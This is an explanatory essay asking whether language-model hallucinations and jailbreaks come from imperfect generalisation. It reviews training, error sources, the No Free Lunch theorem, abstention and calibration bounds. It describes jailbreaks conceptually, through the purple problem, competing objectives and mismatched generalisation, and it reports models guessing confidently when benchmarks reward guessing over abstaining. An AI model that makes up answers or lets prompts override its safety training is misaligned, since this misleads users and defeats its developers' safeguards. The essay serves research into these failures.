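# Do hallucinations and jailbreaks come from imperfect generalisation in language models?

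## Language models as fitted mappings

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers choose a family of mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters), and an algorithm adjusts them until the function's outputs match a large set of training examples. The resulting function is called a fitted mapping, and nobody writes down the rules it uses to turn input into output. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on fitted mappings, and people use them on questions that the training examples did not cover.

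Such chatbots are known to state falsehoods with confidence, and some prompts get past the training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. One proposed explanation for both failures is that a function may match its examples and still give wrong outputs on other inputs, because the examples did not determine what it should do there. This is usually called imperfect generalisation, and how much it explains depends heavily on how broadly one defines the term.

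### The two failures

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots abstained (answered "I don't know" or otherwise declined to guess).

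A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) studies a harmless version, in which any output containing the word "purple" counts as unsafe. A jailbreak is then any prompt that makes a model write "purple" after it has been trained not to. Although this rule is precise and real safety rules have vague boundaries, the existing defences tested in the paper, which used extra training or input processing, failed to enforce it.

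Many jailbreaks are adversarial examples, inputs that someone finds or designs to make a model misjudge them. In its review of earlier work, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) repeats a common account in which jailbreaks have two causes. The first is competing objectives, where refusing harm conflicts with other trained aims, such as following instructions. The second is mismatched generalisation, where safety training fails on inputs that the model's other abilities still handle. Only the second is, on its face, a failure of generalisation.

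### From the next token to the whole response

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the lowest level a language model is a function g that takes the text so far and returns the next token. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, writes out how repeated use of g yields a response. For a prompt x, the opening token is g₀(x) = g(x). The program appends it to the prompt and applies g again:

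g₁(x) = g([x, g₀(x)])

g₂(x) = g([x, g₀(x), g₁(x)])

This repeats until g returns a special end token (*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, 2026). Together, the tokens give a single mapping from prompt to response, f(x) = [g₀(x), g₁(x), …, gₙ(x)].

The function g, including its parameters, stays the same at every step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) show in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* how this affects the amount of training data needed. If the answer comes after T steps and the training examples show only prompts and final answers, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T. If the examples also show the intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, the number grows at most with the logarithm of T. Both results hold for a family of functions g of fixed VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a family is. *Optimal Autoregressive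 Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes that models do best when they generate a chain of thought before answering.

Treating g as returning one definite token is a simplification. In practice the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

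p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = ∏ᵢ p̂(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

With chance included, f assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. It is still a fitted mapping.

### What each stage of training adjusts

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The algorithm compares the probabilities from g with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Over the whole corpus, this amounts to minimising the average of −log p̂(x). For texts x from the training distribution p (the probability distribution assumed to generate the training examples), the average is lowest when p̂ = p. Pretraining therefore trains the model to match the distribution of text, which favours true statements only to the extent that the text is true.

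Pretraining also tends to produce calibration, meaning that the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues for a weak form of this. If scaling a whole group of probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum. The paper also reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

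Post-training is further training that turns the text predictor into an assistant, using examples or rewards. With examples, the algorithm fits g to example answers token by token, much as before. With rewards, it scores the whole response f(x) and changes g to make high-scoring responses more probable. The best-known reward method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores come from people's judgements. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

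Pre-training and post-training adjust the same parameters, so post-training can also make things worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five families before and after post-training, on questions about rarely documented facts. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers to which they assigned a probability of at least 0.95. Part of that rise may come from post-training pushing up the probabilities of the models' answers in general, whether right or wrong. Even so, a model's probability no longer gives users much warning that an answer is false.

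### Where the errors come from

Statisticians split the error of a fitted function into parts. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for neural networks, the family to which language models belong. Write L(φ) for the average loss of a function φ on all possible data, and L* for the lowest loss that any function could reach. The trained network's loss then exceeds L* by at most

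[L(φ) − L*] + E_opt + 2E_sta

where φ is any function in the chosen family. The bracket is the approximation error, the shortfall of the family itself. The statistical error E_sta arises because the algorithm sees a finite sample. The optimisation error E_opt is what remains when training stops short of the best fit to that sample. Wrong training targets and unusual inputs lie outside the formula, since it assumes that the data are right and that new inputs resemble the old ones. Kalai and colleagues go through nearly the same list for language models.

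Language models can hallucinate a fact because they saw too few examples of it in training. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model has no basis for giving the date unless it appeared in the training data. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. The right date is in autumn. Such a question is an unfamiliar input, meaning a query that needs knowledge the pretrained model lacks, even if its wording is ordinary. Their paper estimates how much a corpus leaves out using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data, and derives a lower bound on hallucination from it.

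Some errors occur because no model in the chosen family can represent the target. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" alike, because both end in "out of". It will therefore pick the wrong one of "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, and more data does not help. Current models have a related problem with counting letters. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model received the word in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K), which hide the letters. DeepSeek-R1 counts reliably because it spells the word out first, and the extra applications of g perform computation that a direct answer omits.

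**Training can stop at a poor fit** even when the family contains a good function. Xu describes the plainest symptom, an answer that contradicts a fact in the training data, and considers it correctable in principle because the data are finite. Invented references to books and articles may be another symptom. Kalai and colleagues point out that publications usually appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so scarcity is a weak explanation for the many references that models make up. They suspect that neural networks are bad at storing titles. This example doesn't show whether that is a limit of the family or a failure of fit.

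**Wrong training targets.** A corpus contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and a model that repeats them has fitted its data well. Rewards can also be wrong. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a score. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors. Developers who select models by such scores therefore favour confident guessing.

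**Inputs unlike the training data.** An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the training distribution would produce. Kalai and colleagues suggest "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as a question that a corpus may rarely contain. If "lead" and "heavy" often occur together, a model may answer "lead" even though the question gives both weights as a pound. The model would then be following a shortcut association, a frequent link in the training data, despite contrary evidence in the prompt. A model can also produce unusual inputs for itself, because g always continues text from the corpus during pretraining but continues its own output in use. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes how an early wrong token can lead to further errors, each building on the last.

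Only the last of these five sources requires a strange input, while the other four can produce a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Generalisation error includes errors from all five, because it is the error rate on new inputs, whether or not they come from the training distribution. Joshi and colleagues write this kind of error as the probability that a learned function h gives an output h(x) that differs from the correct answer when x comes from a distribution D, which need not be unusual. So "imperfect generalisation" is broader than "out-of-distribution failure", and evidence that a hallucination arose on a normal prompt does not count against imperfect generalisation as its cause.

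### Three points and two curves

Suppose the training data are the points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,4). The obvious rule is y = x². The rule y = x² + x(x−1)(x−2) fits just as well, because the extra term is zero at all three points.

| x | y = x² | y = x² + x(x−1)(x−2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training point) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (training point) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (training point) | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 |

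Both curves have zero training error, but they differ everywhere except at the three training points. At x = 1.5, in the middle of the data, the gap is 0.375. At x = 3, just outside the data, it is 6. The three points give no reason to call either curve right. Multiplying the added product by any number c gives another curve through all three points, so the value at x = 3 can be anything. A fourth training point at (3,9) would rule out the second curve, but adding any multiple of x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) to the first curve would give other curves that fit all four points.

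In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) discuss the same situation in neural networks, where it is called underspecification. Many parameter settings reach an equally low loss, but some of them solve the task in different ways and so behave differently outside the training distribution. They conclude that standard tests alone cannot establish that a widely used system is safe.

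Xu draws a picture much like the table, in which one output lies off the expected curve. A reader would call that output a hallucination, but Xu points out that it might turn out to be a fact. He bases his argument that hallucination is a generalisation problem on this observation. Abstaining everywhere except at the training points would avoid the errors, but it would also prevent the system from answering new questions. Xu notes that a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to answer 1\*2, even if that question was not in its training data.

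### Why very large networks do not simply memorise

Large neural networks often predict well between their training points even when they have more freedom than data, despite what the example suggests and statistics textbooks long warned. The same kind of network that can memorise purely random labels for images will also learn from true labels to classify new images well. As parameters increase, the error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

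The survey *Deep learning* (2021) held that a "fundamentally new principle" seemed to be at work. Part of its explanation was that the training algorithm favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees that the principle is new. He points out that simple linear models show the same effects and that decades-old theory accounts for them. He attributes the effects to a flexible family of functions combined with a mild preference for the simpler ones.

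His running example is a polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. For the two curves above, let the penalty be the sum of γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ = 2. The curve y = x² has a penalty of 4. The other curve, which multiplies out to x³ − 2x² + 2x, has a penalty of 8 + 16 + 8 = 32. The penalty therefore strongly favours x², although it still allows cubic terms. This preference doesn't prove that x² is the right curve. Among all cubics through the three points, the one with the lowest penalty has c = 3/13, which differs from both curves and gives about 10.4 at x = 3.

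Wilson backs the intuition with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here R(h) is the expected error of the fitted function h, R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples, Δ is the range of the loss, and P(h) is a weight fixed in advance, larger for simpler functions. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so even a huge network has a good guarantee if it fits the data and compresses into a small file. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress better after training. He also cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a setting fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with ones trained in the ordinary way. This is evidence that the training algorithm is not the only reason networks generalise. However, the guarantee covers only new inputs from the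 same distribution as the training examples, which matters for jailbreaks.

Wilson adds that many language models do not have more parameters than data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or some 450 megabytes for a billion parameters. In its experiments on datasets of increasing size, models memorised until they reached that capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised particular examples less and began to generalise.

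People disagree about how far all this justifies the phrase "curve fitting". The forum post *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* defends the phrase: a network approximates a function from examples, and the surprise of the 2010s was that the approximation holds up on new inputs. A commenter replied that every published guarantee of this is vacuous in practice. This is too strong, because Wilson cites one that caps a network's error on a standard image test at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Some rules that a tiny circuit can compute are very hard for networks to learn, while protein folding turned out to be learnable after people had searched for its regularities for decades without success. Nobody has a measure of simplicity that correctly predicts which rules networks can learn.

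A model produced by curve fitting may still contain something that deserves to be called understanding. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research that has found circuits in trained networks that track which person in a sentence is the indirect object, and structures that seem to carry out mathematical operations. They expect these learned procedures to be messier than ordinary programs, often mixing partial programs with rules of thumb. Fitting could produce a network that adds two numbers by a general procedure or one that stores a list of sums. Both would be fitted mappings, and their outputs would differ only on sums that were not in the list.

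## What the explanation claims and what would refute it

Xu and Plaut have both recently argued that failures of language models are failures of generalisation. Xu argues this about hallucinations, and Plaut, in the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues it about a much wider group of failures that includes jailbreaks. They mean slightly different things by "failures of generalisation", and some versions of the claim are so broad that no experiment could refute them.

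### Xu's argument that hallucination is inevitable

Xu lists three sources of error that people share with machines. The world may change, leaving a learner with old facts, such as that Chang'an is the capital of China. A learner's memory may drift from what it once saw, which Xu calls false memorisation. Or the facts may fit several rules and the learner may settle on the wrong one, as people did when they put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Xu calls this false generalisation. He treats the first kind of error as outdated knowledge and uses "hallucination" only for the other two.

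Xu considers false memorisation correctable, but he thinks false generalisation can't be corrected if an intelligent system has to work in unbounded space and time, on tasks that nobody listed in advance (his Open World assumption). No finite experience can guarantee right answers under those conditions. He accepts that more data and careful optimisation could make hallucinations rare if new inputs follow the regularities of the training data (his Closed World assumption).

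This argument is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests, because a learner without a guarantee of zero errors might still make only one error in a million answers. The conclusion also holds for every learner, humans included, so it cannot explain why o4-mini gives far more wrong answers than GPT-5-mini to the same questions. False memorisation is a failure to fit the training data, so only part of what Xu calls hallucination is a generalisation problem in the strict sense.

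Xu's claim that hallucination is inevitable is also in tension with his point about finite data. Against earlier impossibility proofs, he points out that real prompts and responses have limited length, so a large enough training set could in theory contain them all and remove every error. His argument therefore has to rest on the impossibility of collecting all the facts, which is a practical limit, though surely a real one. It cannot rest on changes in the world, because he has already classed the resulting errors as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination.

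### What the No Free Lunch theorem adds

Xu supports his argument with the No Free Lunch theorem, which he takes to mean that nobody can call one learned mapping better than another without an assumption about the test data. He cites the 1997 version, which concerns optimisation, the search for the best of many candidates. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) examines the theorems for learning from labelled examples, which bear more directly on his point.

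The simplest example is a person who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Three mornings have eight possible histories. Any fixed method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is right half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

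The result follows from giving each history the same weight in the average. If all histories are equally likely, earlier mornings carry no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read the theorem as a statement about a universe in which learning is impossible. David Wolpert, who proved the original results, held that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting also needs a justification, and that Wolpert gave none.

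Real data look nothing like a sample from that universe. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures structure by the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Among all strings of n bits, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string, which for k = 20 is about one in 500,000. Yet trained networks compressed the labels of most of the real datasets tested to far below the length of a plain encoding. Networks are also biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and so did models of the same type with random parameters. Equal weighting rules out this match between data and learner.

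Goldblum and colleagues distinguish learning problems on which some learner does badly from strange or adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails. This matters for jailbreaks because the theorem is about learning problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald do defend a weaker statement, that for any method that goes from data alone to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly while another method does well. This is enough to establish Xu's claim that no learner has a guarantee, but the example of two curves through three points already showed that. We can't use the weaker statement to predict how often a model will hallucinate or which questions it will get wrong.

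### Could a model simply abstain?

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Xu makes a similar objection to other authors' claims, noting that a system could avoid many supposedly inevitable wrong answers by abstaining. To defend his own claim, he relies on the example of 1\*2, which a useful system should answer even if the question was not in its training data.

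The example counts against his argument, because every mapping that obeys "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" gives 2, so the system has no reason to abstain. It needs to abstain only where mappings that fit its data disagree. With the two curves in the earlier table, a cautious learner would answer at x = 2, where they agree, and decline at x = 3, where they don't.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn this idea into an algorithm for yes/no questions. It first fits a function h to the labelled training examples. Then it receives the test inputs without their answers, and an adversary may have chosen them. It searches for another function that agrees with h on the training inputs but often disagrees with h on the test inputs, and abstains wherever the two differ. It repeats this until it finds no more such functions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

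(share of ordinary inputs refused) + (share of test inputs answered wrongly) ≤ ε

where ε shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for n training examples and a family of functions of VC dimension d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million examples and d = 100 give ε = 0.01.

The guarantee limits refusals only on ordinary inputs. If the test inputs have no overlap with the training distribution, the algorithm may refuse all of them. The guarantee also assumes that the right answers stay the same after training and that the algorithm sees a batch of test inputs before it decides which ones to answer. This setting is very different from that of a chatbot, which answers open-ended questions one at a time. Still, the result shows that a system can refuse some inputs without being limited to reciting a database. In an open world, a system has to make some errors or refuse some inputs, and Xu's conclusion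 holds only for a system that cannot refuse.

Allowing abstention also weakens his use of the No Free Lunch theorem. If every possible set of answers is weighted equally, a guess on an unseen yes/no question is wrong half the time. If the penalty is 1 for an error and less than ½ for an abstention, a learner that always abstains on unseen questions does better than any learner that guesses, so methods no longer perform equally on average.

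Released models can already decline selectively, at least in tests of risky tasks. In an experiment reported by Plaut, 12 language models worked through 144 tasks with simulated tools. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that stressed safety without offering the option to quit, so part of the gain may come from being reminded to be careful.

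### Does a hallucination detector inherit the problem?

Developers could train a second model to catch the first one's errors. Xu objects that this detector must also generalise to new cases, so it has the same problem. Xu is right that a detector can't guarantee catching every error, but an imperfect one can still catch most of them. If a model answers 10% of questions wrongly and a detector catches four fifths of those answers, users see wrong answers to 2% of questions. The objection matters in practice only if detectors tend to fail on the same inputs as the models they check.

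Hallucinations and jailbreaks may sometimes come from imperfect generalisation. Plaut describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask for help and tried several methods for recognising when it should. Some elaborate detectors of unusual inputs did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtle change. A simple rule, asking when no action had a high probability, did better.

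The same simple signal works fairly well in language models. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer predicted whether that answer was right. This held even for chat models that post-training had made less well calibrated, and the prediction was better in more capable models.

### Plaut's wider claim

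Plaut argues that developers presumably would not release a system that behaved badly in training, so bad behaviour after release probably comes from a difference between training and deployment. He calls this difference distribution shift, and he calls wrong behaviour under it misgeneralisation. Jailbreaks fit the description because safety training protects a model only if it carries over to inputs designed to defeat it. He calls this an adversarial shift, unlike the natural shift that occurs when a hospital uses a network trained on another hospital's X-rays.

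He argues that better training cannot remove the problem entirely, because the data may not determine the right behaviour. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then find a vase there. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

Plaut doesn't count a fault as misgeneralisation if it was already present in training, whether developers missed it because it was rare or noticed it and accepted it. He also excludes most privacy problems and harm that arises when several agents interact, even though each is safe alone. He presents distribution shift as one useful way to look at safety among others.

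Plaut includes hallucination in his list of harms, but his first exception excludes many cases of it. A pretrained model that invents a birthday for an obscure person makes the same kind of error on questions from its own training distribution. This counts as a generalisation error under the broader definition, but under Plaut's it counts only if something about the question differs from training. Jailbreaks fit his definition better, although it would also exclude a harmful request that closely resembles the safety examples and still succeeds.

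### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the explanation is that every hallucination and every jailbreak is an error of a fitted function. This is nearly true by definition, because language models are fitted functions and people call these outputs errors. The obvious objection is that the claim is trivial, since it would be just as true if models failed only on the most common questions or if post-training caused every failure. Correct answers also come from the same fitted function, so this origin doesn't distinguish them from errors.

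"Nearly" is needed because an output is an error only relative to a target. A model that repeats a popular myth is wrong if the target is the truth, but not if the target is its corpus. The target is harder to state for jailbreaks, since the developer's written policy, intention and safety examples may all differ. Xu recognises the danger of counting every error as a failure of generalisation, and imagines a tester who changes the right answer to "1+1=?" each time the model learns it. The model is always wrong, for reasons unrelated to how it generalises.

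A stronger version of the explanation is that **failure rates rise with distance from the training data**. This version is more useful because it could be false. Plaut's mathematical work makes a similar assumption, that an agent can transfer what it knows between similar situations, but less reliably as the similarity falls. Some support comes from world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change in response to actions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a network that is given an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the walls of a maze from its training data. Physically impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in the game Pong, were most frequent in states that the data covered poorly. But these networks predict images rather than text, and the paper also describes a kind of hallucination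 in which the prediction looks plausible but ignores the player's action.

The strongest version of the explanation is that **one mechanism produces both failures**. Neither Xu nor Plaut argues for it. Xu's paper doesn't discuss jailbreaks, and Plaut puts both failures under one heading without claiming a common cause inside the model. Evidence for the distance claim would not establish it, because distance could cause the two failures through separate mechanisms, and fixing one might then leave the other unchanged.

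### What counts as "outside the distribution"?

To test the distance claim, researchers need to know how far an input lies from the training data, but Plaut notes that developers usually keep pretraining data private. He suggests that post-training data may be easier to work with, but an input can be unusual for post-training and ordinary for pretraining. A harmful request in a rarely used language might be an example, if the model learned the language in pretraining but was trained on few refusals in it. Any claim that an input is outside the training distribution therefore needs to specify the stage of training.

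Researchers can get around the secrecy by studying models whose training data are public. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, estimates that for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlap by no more than 5% with a set of unusual images. It then uses this estimate as a premise in an argument about closed models. But low overlap is weak evidence that an input is unusual, because almost any long sum that a user types is an ordinary sum even though it is missing from the training data.

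Interpolation can be defined more exactly as prediction inside the convex hull of the training points, and extrapolation as prediction outside it. The hull is the region made up of all weighted averages of those points. For the training points 0, 1 and 2, it is the interval from 0 to 2, so x = 1.5 lies inside and x = 3 outside. One might expect a model to be reliable inside the hull and unreliable outside.

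Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show why this fails for high-dimensional data. If N training points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, then for large d a new point almost certainly falls outside their convex hull unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. The intuition, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary.

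Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a standard image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, about 90% of new ImageNet pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, but when they kept 30, about 1% did. Such networks still classify new pictures well, so being outside the hull does not predict failure. By this definition nearly every prompt is out of distribution, including the ones that models answer correctly.

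Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the apparent number of dimensions is misleading. He found that compressing the last internal layer of small image networks from 128 numbers to 8, or even 4, preserved their accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images did lie inside the hull. But closeness to individual training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, and the relationship was stronger in better networks.

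This makes the distance claim hold for handwritten digits and small photographs, but the distance is measured in the network's own representation. If a network misclassifies a jailbreak as a harmless request, it may also place the jailbreak close to harmless requests. The same error that caused the failure would then make the prompt look familiar.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, try to measure how unfamiliar an input is to a language model from the model's internal state. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates this state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Their score rises when the approximation is inaccurate or needs many patterns, especially rare ones. They tested it on a small model trained only on stories without typos, so text with typos was known to be out of distribution. Adding a typo to every word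 raised the number of active patterns by nearly 30%.

Results from released models are harder to interpret. Typos in 5% of the words cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test from 66.7% to 51.0%. It is unclear whether this drop supports the distance claim, because the web is full of misspellings and nobody outside the developer can say how unusual these questions were compared with Llama's training data.

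Measures of strangeness also disagree. In the small model, the new score's correlation with two established measures was below 0.09 in absolute value, so it ranked texts in an almost unrelated order. Suresh and colleagues found that their score was the best of the three at choosing texts for further training on typos. This result supports the score, but it is not evidence that the score predicts hallucinations or jailbreaks.

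Their result on jailbreaks shows how easily such a measure becomes circular. They took the 100 patterns most correlated with a jailbreak's success and found an average of 10.2 active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in unsuccessful ones. A gap was bound to appear, because they had chosen patterns that correlated with success. The total number of active patterns was also higher in successful jailbreaks, and that comparison isn't circular. A fair test would fix the measure before anyone knows which inputs fail. Experiments in which researchers choose the training data come closest to this.

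### Predictions that separate the explanations

The weakest version of the claim makes no predictions, so only the other two can compete with rival explanations. Four rivals matter most:

- Rewarded guessing: scoring makes a guess worth more than an abstention.
- Competing objectives: another trained aim outweighs refusal.
- Failure to use known facts: a model has learned the right answer but doesn't produce it.
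- Character shift: a prompt or further training changes the kind of speaker that the model imitates.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Failures rise with a distance fixed in advance, among tasks of equal difficulty; training on nearby examples reduces them | Failure rates are flat across distances, or as high on training examples as on new inputs |
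| One mechanism for both failures | A change in training that acts on the mechanism moves hallucination and jailbreak rates together | Changes that reliably reduce one failure leave the other as it was |
| Rewarded guessing | Penalising errors more than abstentions reduces hallucinations, even if the model learns no new facts | Models trained with such penalties guess as often as before |
| Competing objectives | Jailbreaks succeed even on requests close to the safety examples, if the prompt strengthens a rival aim | Success rates stay the same when the rival aim is removed |
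| Failure to use known facts | Another wording, or a measurement inside the model, recovers the right answer | No wording or measurement recovers the facts behind most hallucinations |
| Character shift | Truthfulness and refusal change together, including on unrelated topics | Failures stay confined to particular prompts, with no wider change in behaviour |

Some of these explanations can be true together. Distance may determine whether a model knows an answer, while scoring determines whether it guesses when it doesn't know. An experiment can separate the two effects by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the penalty for errors. Hallucinations in a model that has only been pretrained don't refute the rewarded-guessing explanation, because Kalai and colleagues attribute those hallucinations to a statistical cause and use benchmark scoring to explain why they persist.

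Other results are ambiguous. A model that gives the right date under one wording and a wrong date under another has failed both to use a known fact and to generalise across wordings. The distance claim helps explain this only if the wording that fails is also the less familiar one. Jailbreaks allow a clearer comparison. When a harmful request closely resembles the safety examples, the distance claim predicts that the model will refuse, while the competing-objectives explanation predicts that it will comply if a rival aim is strong enough.

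The claim that hallucinations and jailbreaks share a single mechanism is the hardest to test, because separate studies of the two use different models, training data and measures of distance. Testing it requires an experiment that changes one factor in a model's training and then measures both failures in that model.

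## Mathematical results on hallucination

A language model can produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training data is true and every prompt is ordinary. Kalai and colleagues proved this in 2025 by relating the task of writing valid text to the task of telling valid text from errors. Roughly, if a calibrated model's probabilities do badly at telling valid text from errors, the model must also do badly at writing valid text.

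The claim needs a proof because some models never err. A model that always answers "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only repeats passages from an error-free corpus. But neither matches the distribution of text, which is the aim of pretraining. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would not err either, but training it would take an impractical amount of data.

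### The is-it-valid problem

Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid or an error. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The training distribution p gives all its probability to valid texts. The model p̂ may give some probability to errors, and its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the total probability it gives them.

Now imagine a quiz in which half of the texts come from p and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to label each text as valid or as an error, which Kalai and colleagues call the is-it-valid problem. A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. The proof labels a text x as valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and as an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of the quiz that these labels get wrong. Then for any model,

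err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term measures miscalibration. It is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the threshold, so δ is the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof handles the two kinds of wrong label separately. An error labelled "valid" has a probability above 1/|E| under the model but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the quiz, so each such mistake adds more than twice its weight to err. The other kind of mistake is a valid text below the threshold. Let B be the set of all texts below the threshold. The valid texts in B have total probability p(B) in the training distribution and half of that in the quiz. The model also gives B a total probability of p(B), to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of this goes to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, and the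 rest goes to errors.

For example, suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the training distribution always gives the right date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. Four simple models give these values:

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among 365 dates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
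| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |
| Has memorised the right date | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

"None" means that the formula gives a negative number. The bound is almost exact for the first model, which is calibrated but has no information about the answer. A model without the answer can avoid errors only if it is miscalibrated, as the third model is. Miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors, since the second model is also miscalibrated and is always wrong.

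### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over texts from p. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in T by a number s and then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 1. The loss becomes

L(s) = constant − p(T) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(T))

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), and the size of that slope is δ. If a model puts 60% of its probability on texts in T but only 50% of real text is in T, the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller would lower the loss. A training algorithm that can make this adjustment has therefore not reached a minimum while δ is large.

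Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gives every text the same probability has δ = 0, even if it has learned nothing about language. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing how often the model's probability exceeds the threshold for real texts and for its own outputs.

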